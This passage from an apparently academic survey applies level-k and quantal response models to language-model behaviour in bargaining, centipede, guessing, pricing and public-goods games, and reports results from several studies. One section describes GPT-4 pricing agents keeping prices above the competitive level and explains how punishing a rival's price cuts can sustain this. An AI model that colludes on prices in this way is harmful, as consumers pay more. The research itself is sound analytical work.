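Level-k predictions for this game depend heavily on the anchor, which is the assumed behaviour of level-0 players. Suppose level-0 players make random offers and accept any offer half the time. A level-1 player 1 then offers nothing, because a better offer would be no more likely to be accepted. A level-1 player 2 who refuses in round 1 would demand the whole $2.50 in round 2, expecting to get it half the time and otherwise to get an average of $0.63 in round 3. Refusing is therefore worth 0.5 × 2.50 + 0.5 × 0.63 = $1.56, so a level-2 player 1 offers that amount.

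Now suppose that level-0 players offer half of the current pie and reject anything less. A level-1 player 1 therefore offers $2.50. A level-1 player 2 expects to get half of the second pie, or $1.25, so a level-2 player 1 offers $1.25. The table continues both calculations, assuming that players above level 0 accept when indifferent.

| Level of player 1 | First offer, if level 0 accepts at random | First offer, if level 0 insists on half |
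|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $1.56 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $1.88 | $1.88 |
| 4 and above | $1.25 | $1.25 |

No level above 0 offers as much as $2.11 with the random anchor. With the equal-split anchor, a population of 69 percent level 1 and 31 percent level 2 would offer $2.11 on average, but mostly because the equal split was built into the anchor.

Neither anchor can explain the offers to robots. A level-k player's only errors are about the opponent, so a player who is told that the robot plays the equilibrium should offer it $1.25. In his slides, Crawford also sorts the subjects into levels, but by how far ahead they look. Level-0 subjects treat round 1 as the whole game, level-1 subjects look one round ahead, and level-2 subjects look to the end. A selfish player who looks one round ahead thinks that player 2 could keep all of the second pie, and so offers $2.50.

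An offer of half can therefore come from fairness, from a belief that the other player insists on half, or from looking only one round ahead. Changing the pie sizes would separate limited foresight from the other two explanations. If the pies were $5.00, $1.50 and $0.75 in successive rounds, a player who looks one round ahead would offer $1.50, while a fair player would still offer $2.50. The equilibrium offer would be $0.75.

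AQRE also predicts generous offers, because player 1 loses more by offering too little than by offering too much. Offering 50 cents more than necessary costs player 1 50 cents, but offering 50 cents too little leads to a refusal, which costs $2.50 if equilibrium play follows. Suppose player 1 can offer any amount and both players have a precision of 1.7 per dollar, the value that best fits the human data from the four-move centipede game. Player 2 then refuses an offer of $1.25 about 40 percent of the time, the most profitable offer is about $1.70, and the average offer is a little over $1.80. Precision would have to fall to about 0.4 per dollar to raise the average to $2.11, but nearly four in ten offers would then exceed half of the pie, and people seldom offer that much.

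### Bargaining without a last round

Most real negotiations have no fixed last round to reason back from. Ariel Rubinstein solved this case in 1982. Each player has a discount factor δ, the share of a payoff's value that remains after a delay of one round. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Each proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless, so x = 1 − δ₂y and y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving these gives

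x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

and the other player accepts immediately. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) uses this formula in a bargaining agent.

The more patient player gets more. If both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer keeps 53 percent. If the proposer's is 0.9 and the responder's is 0.4, the proposer keeps 94 percent. If the two are reversed, the proposer keeps only 16 percent. If the $5.00 pie kept halving forever, the first offer would be $1.67 instead of $1.25, because player 1 would no longer make the last proposal.

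### Delay in a supply chain

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models. In each, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, at about 80 units, or low, at about 40. Both sides know the discount factors. The prompts gave the payoff formulas but no advice on strategy, and the models could send messages with their offers.

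The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires subgame perfection and also requires players to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. When the buyer opens, the two sides agree in round 1. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

In the main comparison, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played against copies of themselves. The table follows Liang and Xu's grouping, in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max are the flagships, and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B are the baseline models.

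| Players | Rounds | Share of possible joint profit | Share left after the cost of delay | Contracts that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

The models agreed in 98.9 percent of negotiations, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. They settled sooner when delay reduced the contract's value more, but not nearly soon enough. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4, they still took 2.63 rounds on average, although a contract signed in round 3 was worth only 16 percent of what it would have been worth to the buyer in round 1.

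Noisy acceptance is unlikely to explain so much delay. If responders accepted each offer with probability one half, negotiations would last about two rounds on average. An average of three rounds requires responders to refuse most offers, which makes sense only if most offers are worse than waiting. Noise also does not explain why the flagship models took longest, since they never signed a loss-making contract and so seem to be the most careful players.

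Shallow reasoning can cause delay, because level-k players misjudge each other. In the shrinking-pie game with the random anchor, two level-1 players agree only in round 3. Player 1 offers nothing, player 2 refuses because they expect to get $1.56 by waiting, and player 2 then also offers nothing. Two level-2 players also take three rounds, while two level-3 players agree at once. Some of Liang and Xu's results fit this explanation. Gemini 3 Pro's first offers claimed 82 to 92 percent of the joint profit for itself, and giving GPT-5.2 more reasoning effort shortened its negotiations without changing how the profit was divided.

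On the other hand, sellers sometimes earned more by holding out. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5 mini, it took 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5 mini did when the roles were reversed, and it earned $931 on average, compared with $680. The agents may simply be following the human haggling custom of starting high and coming down slowly. Neither level-k nor quantal-response models include such a custom unless the researcher puts it into level 0.

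A strong preference for agreement would make negotiations shorter, so it can't explain the delay. It may help explain why nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal.

### Average quantities and nearly even splits

Sellers who opened the negotiation proposed 60.5 units on average, almost midway between the two demand levels. With these prices and costs, the best order is 80 units for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one. An order of 60 would waste about $366 of joint profit with either buyer, which is 17 percent of the total when demand is high and 38 percent when it is low. In equilibrium, the seller instead makes an offer that only the high-demand buyer will accept, and learns the buyer's type from the answer.

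Liang and Xu interpret the opening quantity as a rule of thumb that replaces this strategy. A seller who plans for the average buyer ignores differences in how buyers will respond. This is shallow reasoning in the everyday sense, but a level-1 seller with a random anchor would expect every contract to have the same chance of acceptance, and so would demand as much money as possible for as few units as possible. Noise could produce an average near 60 if individual offers were spread across the whole range. The average alone can't rule this out, since sellers who proposed 40 half the time and 80 the other half would have the same average.

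The buyers used their private information better. Their opening proposals averaged 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, close to the best quantities. A high-demand buyer can gain by pretending that demand is low. According to an automated classification of the models' reasoning, high-demand buyers tried this 13.8 percent of the time and low-demand buyers 1.3 percent. But high-demand buyers did it least when they were impatient, which is when they have the most reason to in equilibrium.

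All nine models also divided the profit more evenly than in equilibrium. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer got 40 percent, compared with about 13 percent in equilibrium. When the buyer was patient and the seller impatient, the buyer got 71 percent, compared with about 91 percent in equilibrium. Reversing the patience therefore raised the buyer's share by 31 percentage points, rather than the 78 points expected in equilibrium.

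This result could come from noise or from a preference for even splits, since both pull average offers towards the middle of the possible range. It could also come from level-1 play, because a level-1 player who expects the other side to insist on half would always offer half. A fixed rule of splitting evenly can't be the whole explanation, since the shares did respond to patience.

Large differences between companies' models complicate all of these explanations. In self-play, buyers got 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. With Qwen3-Max, the buyer got 91 percent. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other two companies' flagship models, it kept 27 percent. A general preference for fairness can't explain such one-sided deals. A single level or precision for each model can't easily explain them either, because in self-play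 the same model was both buyer and seller. Qwen3-Max seems to bargain weakly when it plays the seller.

The loss-making contracts suggest another kind of error. GPT-4o mini signed them in 36 percent of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 percent, despite instructions to refuse them. These were the only two of the nine models that do not reason before answering. In 79 percent of the cases that Liang and Xu examined, a buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Level-k and quantal response models assume that players know what each outcome is worth to them. If a language model gets the arithmetic wrong, a researcher who fits λ will record the mistake as noise.

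### Alternating offers with known payoffs

Private information makes the supply-chain results harder to interpret. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, ran simpler games in which both sides knew all the payoffs. They told five models to be rational and self-interested, and compared the results with theory in 62 settings, some of which involved persuasion instead of bargaining. The correlation with theory was 0.89 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models. It was between 0.28 and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, which answer without long reasoning.

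o3 played itself 12 times in each of two versions of a bargaining game. The two sides divided a total of 2/3, and the proposer could keep between half and all of it. Neither version had a known last round. When one side made all the offers, it got everything, after 1.33 rounds on average. Theory predicts this because a responder who never gets to propose can't gain by refusing. When the two sides took turns proposing, they split the total equally in ten of the 12 games and agreed after 2.17 rounds on average.

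The version with a fixed proposer shows that o3 does not insist on even splits when its prompt tells it to be selfish. The version with alternating offers is less informative because two patient players should split almost equally in equilibrium, so equilibrium play and a fairness rule both predict the observed split. The extra round of delay does not fit equilibrium, but 12 games with a standard deviation of 1.53 rounds provide little evidence about its cause. Uneven discount factors would make this a better test because the equilibrium split would then be far from equal.

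The shrinking-pie game would be even more informative. An experimenter could give a model several sets of pies, such as $5.00, $1.50 and $0.75, and compare the offers it makes when playing a copy of itself with those it makes when playing a program that it knows plays the equilibrium. Making the model request each pie size separately would be roughly equivalent to having it open boxes. A model that never requests the third pie size can't be using backward induction.

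### Generous trades

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, language models and specially written Bayesian agents play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player privately values chips of the other colours at between 10 cents and $1. The players take turns proposing trades, for nine proposals in all. The researchers recruited 216 people, then repeated the games these people had played with groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian agents.

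In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the highest possible total gain and the language models up to 62 percent. The Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80 percent across all versions. People and language models got similar results, but the language models proposed cautious trades that left a lot for the other side and were usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fairer and were refused more often.

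A level-1 player who expects random answers would be greedy, so level-1 reasoning does not explain the language models' generosity. Noise might explain it, because asking for too much risks losing the trade. A preference for agreement would also produce it. An experimenter could distinguish these two explanations by changing how much players lose when a proposal is refused. If players could repeat a refused proposal without losing anything, a selfish but noisy player should become greedier, while one who likes agreement should stay generous.

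The language models must have fallen short of the possible total because trades were too small, badly chosen or never made. Generous pricing doesn't explain the shortfall, since the price of a trade mostly moves money between players.

The Bayesian agents did best with very little strategic depth. They assumed that the others would accept any trade that made them immediately better off, chose the best proposal on that assumption, and updated their estimates of the others' values after every answer. In effect, they were level-1 players with a sensible assumption about level-0 behavior. For that game at least, a better model of the other side's values helped more than extra levels of reasoning. An agent also has to use what it knows, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) distinguishes inferring what the other side wants from using that knowledge to bargain better.

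### When walking away is the right move

In many negotiations, neither side knows whether a deal is possible. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave a buyer a secret maximum price and a seller a secret minimum. In some cases the minimum was above the maximum, so the right outcome was no deal. Five frontier models played both roles against each other in 15,000 negotiations.

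The most successful model opened far above its cost, then came down in measured steps, and it got the largest share of the gains and the most deals. High opening prices followed by concessions let a seller charge more to buyers who value the item more, because those buyers tend to accept earlier. A cautious model that conceded quickly got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals. Delay was useful here, whereas in Liang and Xu's game it caused losses that offset most of its benefit. Models that have learned to haggle from examples with secret prices may keep doing so in games where waiting lowers their payoffs.

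Bergemann and colleagues also report that frontier models accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no good deal exists. This could reflect a preference for agreement or small amounts of noise that add up over many offers. If a model has a 10 percent chance of accepting each bad offer, it will accept one in 65 percent of negotiations with ten such offers. Under the logit rule, the chance of accepting an offer should fall steadily as the loss grows, whereas a model driven mainly by a preference for agreement might accept small and large losses almost equally often.

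Their training experiment shows how a preference for agreement can arise. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to imitate examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The number of deals recovered, but the models lost some of the increase in their share. The reward did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal, so the models learned to make deals. An estimate of λ or of a level would have changed during this training even if the models' ability to reason about the other side had stayed the same.

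### Free-form messages

Level-k and quantal response models start from a list of possible actions. A player in the centipede game has two actions at each turn, but a negotiator who can write anything has no such list. This makes the usual level-0 player, who acts at random, hard to define. A random string of words is not an offer, and picking randomly among sensible messages requires the researcher to decide which messages are sensible.

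A related problem with the logit rule is that its predictions change when the researcher lists the options differently, as with the duplicate "take" button in the centipede game. Suppose player 2 refuses the first offer in the shrinking-pie game and player 1 must answer player 2's proposal in round 2. If player 1 first chooses between accepting and refusing, a completely random player accepts half the time. If the program instead lists "accept" alongside every possible counteroffer from $0 to $1.25 in one-cent steps, there are 127 options, and the random player accepts less than 1 percent of the time. When a language model writes a free reply, the researcher cannot tell from it which description of the options is right.

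Researchers can avoid part of the problem by recording formal offers separately from messages, as Bergemann and colleagues did. But the messages still affect play. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers and kept the payoffs the same, the buyer's share in GPT-5 mini's self-play rose from 42 to 51 percent, while outcomes for the two larger Gemini models shifted towards the seller. A level or precision estimated from numerical offers alone may be wrong for the same model when it can also send messages.

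Messages also make it harder to know what the players agreed. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared free dialogue with structured offers, using two models and 30 negotiations per condition. Errors in the program that detected agreements caused most of the gap in success rates between the two formats. After they corrected these errors, the success rates were about 97 and 93 percent in free dialogue and 100 percent with structured offers, a difference of one or two deals.

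A fair comparison would keep the game fixed and change only whether the players can exchange messages. *GLEE* (2024) provides software that runs alternating-offer games between language models with or without messages, and with a last round that the players may or may not know about. Researchers could fit level-k and AQRE models to the games without messages, then check how well the fitted models predict the formal offers in the games with messages. The agent's design also matters. In the bargaining agent that uses Rubinstein's formula, a conventional program calculates the offers and a language model only writes the accompanying text, so a level fitted to the offers would describe the program rather than the language model.

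### Prices above the one-shot equilibrium

Sellers who compete for the same customers also face a sequential game, because each can see the others' earlier prices. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Teo's survey reports that the agents' prices and profits were above the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Small changes in the prompt's wording also affected how high the prices went.

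Noise around one-shot best responses is a poor explanation for prices that are usually high, as a simplified market shows. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. They earn $10 each if both choose high and $6 each if both choose low. If only one chooses low, that seller earns $14 and the other $2. In a single round, the low price earns a seller $4 more whatever the other seller does. Under the logit rule, each seller therefore chooses the high price less than half the time at any positive precision.

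High prices can be the normal outcome if the sellers care about later rounds. Suppose each of two sellers earns 10 per round when both prices are high and 6 when both are low, and a seller that cuts its price first earns 14 in that round. Each seller keeps its price high until the other cuts, and then charges the low price forever. If the chance of another round is δ, keeping the price high is worth 10/(1 − δ) and cutting is worth 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. A careful, selfish player can therefore choose a high price because the other seller would respond to a cut by charging the low price.

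With a longer list of prices, noise can raise the average price somewhat, and so can shallow reasoning if level-0 sellers choose random prices that are high on average. But neither gives a seller a reason to punish a rival. An experimenter could test for punishment by having a programmed rival cut its price once and then return to the old price. If the language model is only choosing noisily around its one-shot best response, the cut should affect its price only by changing its forecast of the rival's next price. A model that is punishing the rival to keep prices high would cut its own price enough to make the rival's cut unprofitable, then raise it again after the rival returned to the old price.

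## The assumption that players share a model of one another

A player's best move depends on what they expect from the others, so level-k and quantal response models both have to specify players' beliefs. In quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player's expectations match the others' actual choice probabilities. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players' beliefs are systematically wrong. Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, starts from the model's usual assumptions that every opponent has a lower level, that level 0 chooses at random, and that everyone takes the same distribution of levels and rescales it over the levels below their own. A further assumption is that everyone believes all three, believes that everyone else believes them, and so on.

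Researchers usually also assume that the shared distribution is the true one. Liu proves that rational players who hold these beliefs and consider each other rational choose as the cognitive hierarchy predicts in all but exceptional games. A similar result holds for the dynamic cognitive hierarchy in sequential games.

In Liu's model, players can reason to any depth. A level-3 player stops after three steps only because they are sure that their opponents stop after two or fewer. We therefore can't tell from choices alone whether a player is unable to reason further or sees no need to. The second possibility is realistic for language models. In October 2025, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that most of the eight models they tested could best-respond to opponents when told that those opponents reasoned at fairly deep levels. When the prompt didn't state the opponent's depth, the models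 usually stopped at level 3 or 4 in the guessing game. In 37 percent of its runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode reasoned past the answer it finally gave and then went back to it.

Both families also usually assume that players choose independently, so the probability of any combination of choices is the product of the players' separate probabilities.

### Two copies with the same level

If a language model has a fixed level, two copies of it share that level, and each wrongly believes that the other is at a lower level. Suppose two level-3 copies play McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move centipede game. Player 1 expects a level-2 opponent who would wait until move 4 to take, so it passes at move 1 and plans to take $1.60 at move 3. Player 2 also expects a level-2 opponent, who would take at move 3, so it takes $0.80 at move 2, leaving Player 1 with $0.20.

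The table repeats this calculation for every level, using the level-k choices worked out earlier.

| Level of both copies | Game ends | Player 1 expects | Player 1 gets | Player 2 expects | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take at move 4 | $1.90 | $0.80 | $0.95 | $3.20 |
| 2 | Take at move 3 | $1.60 | $1.60 | $3.20 | $0.40 |
| 3 | Take at move 2 | $1.60 | $0.20 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| 4 | Take at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $0.10 |
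| 5 and above | Take at move 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.10 |

A player can be wrong about its opponent's level and still predict its move correctly. At level 2, player 1 expects a level-1 opponent to take at move 4, and a level-2 opponent would do the same. But at each level from 1 to 4, at least one copy wrongly predicts how the game will go. Both copies predict it correctly only from level 5 up, where they play the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

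The copies would quickly correct these mistakes if the prompt included earlier games. If each copy best-responds to what the other did in the previous game, the level-3 pair takes at move 1 in the second game, and the level-1 pair does so in the fourth. Without earlier games in the prompt, the copies repeat the same mistake every time.

QRE is easier to reconcile with self-play. Two copies with the same prompt have the same precision, and a model could in principle predict its opponent's behavior from what it would do in the other role. Experiments have to establish whether models make such predictions correctly.

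### What follows from knowing that the opponent is a copy

A level-3 player that learns its opponent is a copy of itself can no longer believe the opponent is level 2. Moving up to level 4 doesn't help, because the copy would move up too. This reasoning stops only at choices that are best responses to each other, which is a Nash equilibrium, or a QRE if both copies allow for noise. In the Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, player 1 takes at once and the two share $0.50.

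The same fact also supports an argument for cooperation. If two copies always decide alike, a player who cooperates can expect its copy to cooperate too. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because the player treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into an equilibrium concept for symmetric games. A strategy that everyone uses is a similarity equilibrium if no player would gain by switching to another, given that each of the other players would make the same switch with probability b. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, but when b is 1, the strategy must be the one that gives the highest payoff when everyone uses it.

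In Affonso's Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A cooperator who considers defecting outright expects 5(1 − b) + 1b, or 5 − 4b, which is less than 3 when b is above one half. Players can also consider defecting with some small probability, and ruling that out requires b to be at least two thirds.

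The centipede game becomes symmetric if a coin toss assigns the roles. Two copies of the same agent that always pass then average $4.00 each, compared with $0.25 under backward induction, and no other shared plan does as well. But by move 4 player 1 has already passed twice and has no choices left, so player 2's move can't be evidence about what player 1 will do. Passing at move 4 makes sense only for a player who keeps to a plan chosen before the coin toss. Without that commitment, player 2 takes, and backward induction applies again.

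Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar their opponent was, from 0 to 100 percent, and asked each to make ten decisions at every score in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, all but GPT-4o defected nearly every time. At 100 percent similarity, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always cooperated, having reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity but never at higher scores.

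Neither level-k nor quantal-response models can reproduce full cooperation by selfish players, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. Generosity is an unlikely explanation, since the language models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the total. But they may not have been reasoning carefully about correlation either. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores based on random noise. Mentioning similarity alone seems to cause some of the cooperation.

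### Beliefs that change with the opponent's label

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli varied how the guessing-game prompt described the opponents. The table gives the most common level for six of their models. "Equilibrium" means the model directly chose the equilibrium guess of 0.

| Model | No description | People | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
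| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Equilibrium | 2 | Equilibrium | 5 |

When the prompt described the opponent as "yourself", all eight models in the study played the equilibrium strategy. Depth of reasoning in this game therefore depends on the opponent as well as the model. Some models went one or two levels deeper against a language model than against a person, and their stated reason was that a language model had learned from human data and so would probably play one level above people.

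These results conflict with the assumption that players share one set of beliefs. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014) notes that in the cognitive hierarchy, players who think the same number of steps have the same beliefs about their opponents. o3 and DeepSeek R1 both played at level 2 against people, but they had different beliefs about language-model opponents. Suppose o3, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode play one another, with a target of two thirds of the average guess and a level-0 average of 50. o3 guesses 0, Claude 9.9 and R1 14.8. The target is 5.5, so Claude wins, and o3 loses because it expected the other two to reason as far as it did.

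A larger experiment allows such expectations to be checked against actual play. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) asked 28 models to guess two thirds of the average 50 times each against people, other AI models and "AI models like you". In a large group, a player who guesses 20 should expect an average of 30, because 20 is two thirds of 30. The table gives some of the median guesses. Its last column gives two thirds of each model's own average guess in the "like you" condition, which is the winning guess in a large group of copies of that model.

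| Model | Against people | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" | Best guess against copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 19 | 8 | 7.75 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 | 7.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30.3 |

GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 are among twelve models that usually guessed 0 against any AI. Their expectations about copies of themselves were almost exactly right, as QRE requires. The two larger Claude models and GPT-4o made the level-k mistake of guessing as if their copies reasoned less deeply than they themselves did.

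The guesses against other AIs were less accurate. If one copy of each of the 28 models had played in a single group, the average would have been about 8.6 and the target about 5.8. The twelve models that guessed 0 would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median guess was 5. These twelve overestimated the others' depth of reasoning, whereas the cognitive hierarchy model assumes that every player underestimates it. In a group of only those twelve, 0 would have been close to the target. The prompt didn't specify which models were playing, so no single guess was clearly correct.

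Kim interprets the differences between conditions as self-awareness, and concludes that most of the advanced models rank themselves as the most rational players. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one game. A model that associates "AI" with perfect rationality would also guess 0 against AIs, even if it represented nothing about itself. The evidence that models distinguish themselves from other AIs is also weak. Only eight of the 21 models that Kim classes as self-aware had a lower median guess against AIs "like you" than against other AIs.

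### People and language models facing each other

The same 21 models typically guessed about 20 against people, which implies an expected average of about 30. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students playing three-person games against each other guessed 29 on average. The expected average therefore looks reasonable, though this is only one sample.

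The students' expectations about language models were much less accurate. When they faced ChatGPT and Claude instead of other students, their average guess fell to 23, although both models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) had guessed 50. The share of students who guessed 0 rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the eleven who guessed 0, six mentioned the models' reasoning ability, and another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number and splitting the prize.

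This mistake did not hurt the students' results, since any guess below 50 beats two guesses of 50. The size of the change is also uncertain. Students always faced the language models after facing each other, so they may have understood the game better by then. Without the one session in which the matching human game came first, the difference in average guesses falls to about 4 and is no longer statistically significant.

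Beliefs about "language models" can also become more accurate because the models improve. The newer models Kim tested in October 2025 guessed far below 50 whoever their opponent was. A company that estimates what people expect from an AI negotiator would have to repeat the estimate as the models and their reputation change.

Repeated games add another difficulty, because the label given to an opponent can change a model's preference for cooperating as well as its prediction of the opponent's play. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in a 20-round public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round, and every point put in the shared pot returned 0.8 points to each player. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, as a copy of the model itself.

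When the prompt told both players to maximize their own payoff, the false label raised average contributions by 2.0 to 3.3 points. A second experiment used reworded prompts that did not ask for reasoning or repeat the opponent's name every round. With the same instruction to maximize payoff, the effect ranged from −0.6 to +0.5 points. Long and Teplica describe the results as slightly weaker in the second experiment, but in this condition the effect nearly disappeared for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 and changed sign for Llama 4 and Qwen3.

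In the third experiment, four real copies of each model played together, and telling the models this affected them differently. It raised contributions by up to 2.5 points per round for Sonnet 4 when the prompt told it to prioritize collective welfare, and for Qwen3 when the prompt told it to be selfish. Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier when prompted to be selfish, and GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

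### From beliefs to moves

Level-k and quantal-response models both assume that players act on their beliefs, either exactly or with noise that depends on payoffs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that language models often fail to best-respond to their own beliefs about the opponent, both the beliefs they state and those researchers decode from their internal activity. When this happens, a researcher who infers a model's beliefs from its moves would get them wrong.

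A model can also play well with a wrong belief. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) reports that a model playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a random opponent identified the opponent correctly only 26 percent of the time, yet chose the best action 87 percent of the time. Defecting is the best response to random play, and the model also tended to defect when unsure. Against tit-for-tat, where the best response is to cooperate, the model misidentified the opponent in almost half of the rounds, and these mistakes lowered its performance. Testing beliefs therefore requires opponents against whom a wrong belief leads to a different move.

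### Whether players choose independently

Copies of a language model can make the same choice without communicating. Suppose two copies always pick whichever action the prompt lists first, as Gemma did in one version of Foster's experiment. Both copies see the actions in the same order, which changes at random between games. Each copy then picks action A in half the games, and both pick it in the same half. If their choices were independent, both would pick A in only a quarter of games. Common training could produce similar correlations between different models if they react alike to the same wording. Foster also points out that an opponent who learns a model's habits from one company's agent could exploit other companies' agents that use the same model with similar prompts.

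In a sequential game, later players respond to earlier moves, so players' choices are related even when the traits they start with are independent. Lin and Palfrey's model draws each player's level independently, so a player learns about the opponent's level only from the opponent's moves. Two copies of the same language model have the same level, so each could infer the other's level from its own.

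*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops the independence assumption. It builds on correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions, one for each player, from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey.

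In the earlier QRE example, each of the two commuters gets 1.25 from taking the main road alone, 0.25 from sharing it, and 0.50 from taking the back road. If a coin toss sends one commuter to each road, neither wants to disobey. They average 0.875 each, compared with 0.50 in the Nash equilibrium where both randomize independently.

Correlated quantal response equilibrium allows some recommendations that players would do better to ignore. Let ρ(a, b) be the probability that the mediator recommends a to one player and b to the other. For every alternative action a′, the condition is

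sum over b of ρ(a, b) × [u(a′, b) − u(a, b)] ≤ γ(a).

The left side is the average gain from playing a′ whenever the mediator recommends a, and γ(a) is the allowed gain, or slack. Suppose the mediator sends both commuters to the back road 20 percent of the time, both to the main road 10 percent, and one to each road the other 70 percent, with either commuter equally likely to get the main road. A commuter who takes the main road whenever the mediator recommends the back road gains 0.20 × 0.75 − 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0625 on average. This distribution is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, but it is allowed when the slack is 0.0625. Many distributions usually satisfy the condition, so the model predicts the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to making all combinations equally likely. Each set of slacks gives exactly one prediction.

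Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the mini version of each, in the twelve two-by-two games that Selten and Chmura had run with people. They also tested games with more actions and a game with three players. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed play, where 0 is a perfect fit.

| Players | Correlated version | Ordinary logit QRE |
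|---|---|---|
| People against people | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Language models against language models | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People against language models | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Three language models | 0.495 | 0.632 |

The correlated version also fitted better on average in six of seven larger two-player games between language models. But it has a separate slack parameter for each action of each player, which gives it four parameters in a two-by-two game, where the observed frequencies contain only three independent numbers. Logit QRE has one parameter. Zhao and colleagues measured both fits on the data they used for estimation, which favours the more flexible model.

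They also fitted a version with a single slack to the human data, which is a fairer comparison. Its average error was 0.0072, compared with 0.0093 for logit QRE. It fitted better in six games, worse in five, and equally well in one. Even that advantage need not come from correlation between individual players, because the human data are averages over several groups of subjects, and combining groups with different habits can make independent choices look correlated.

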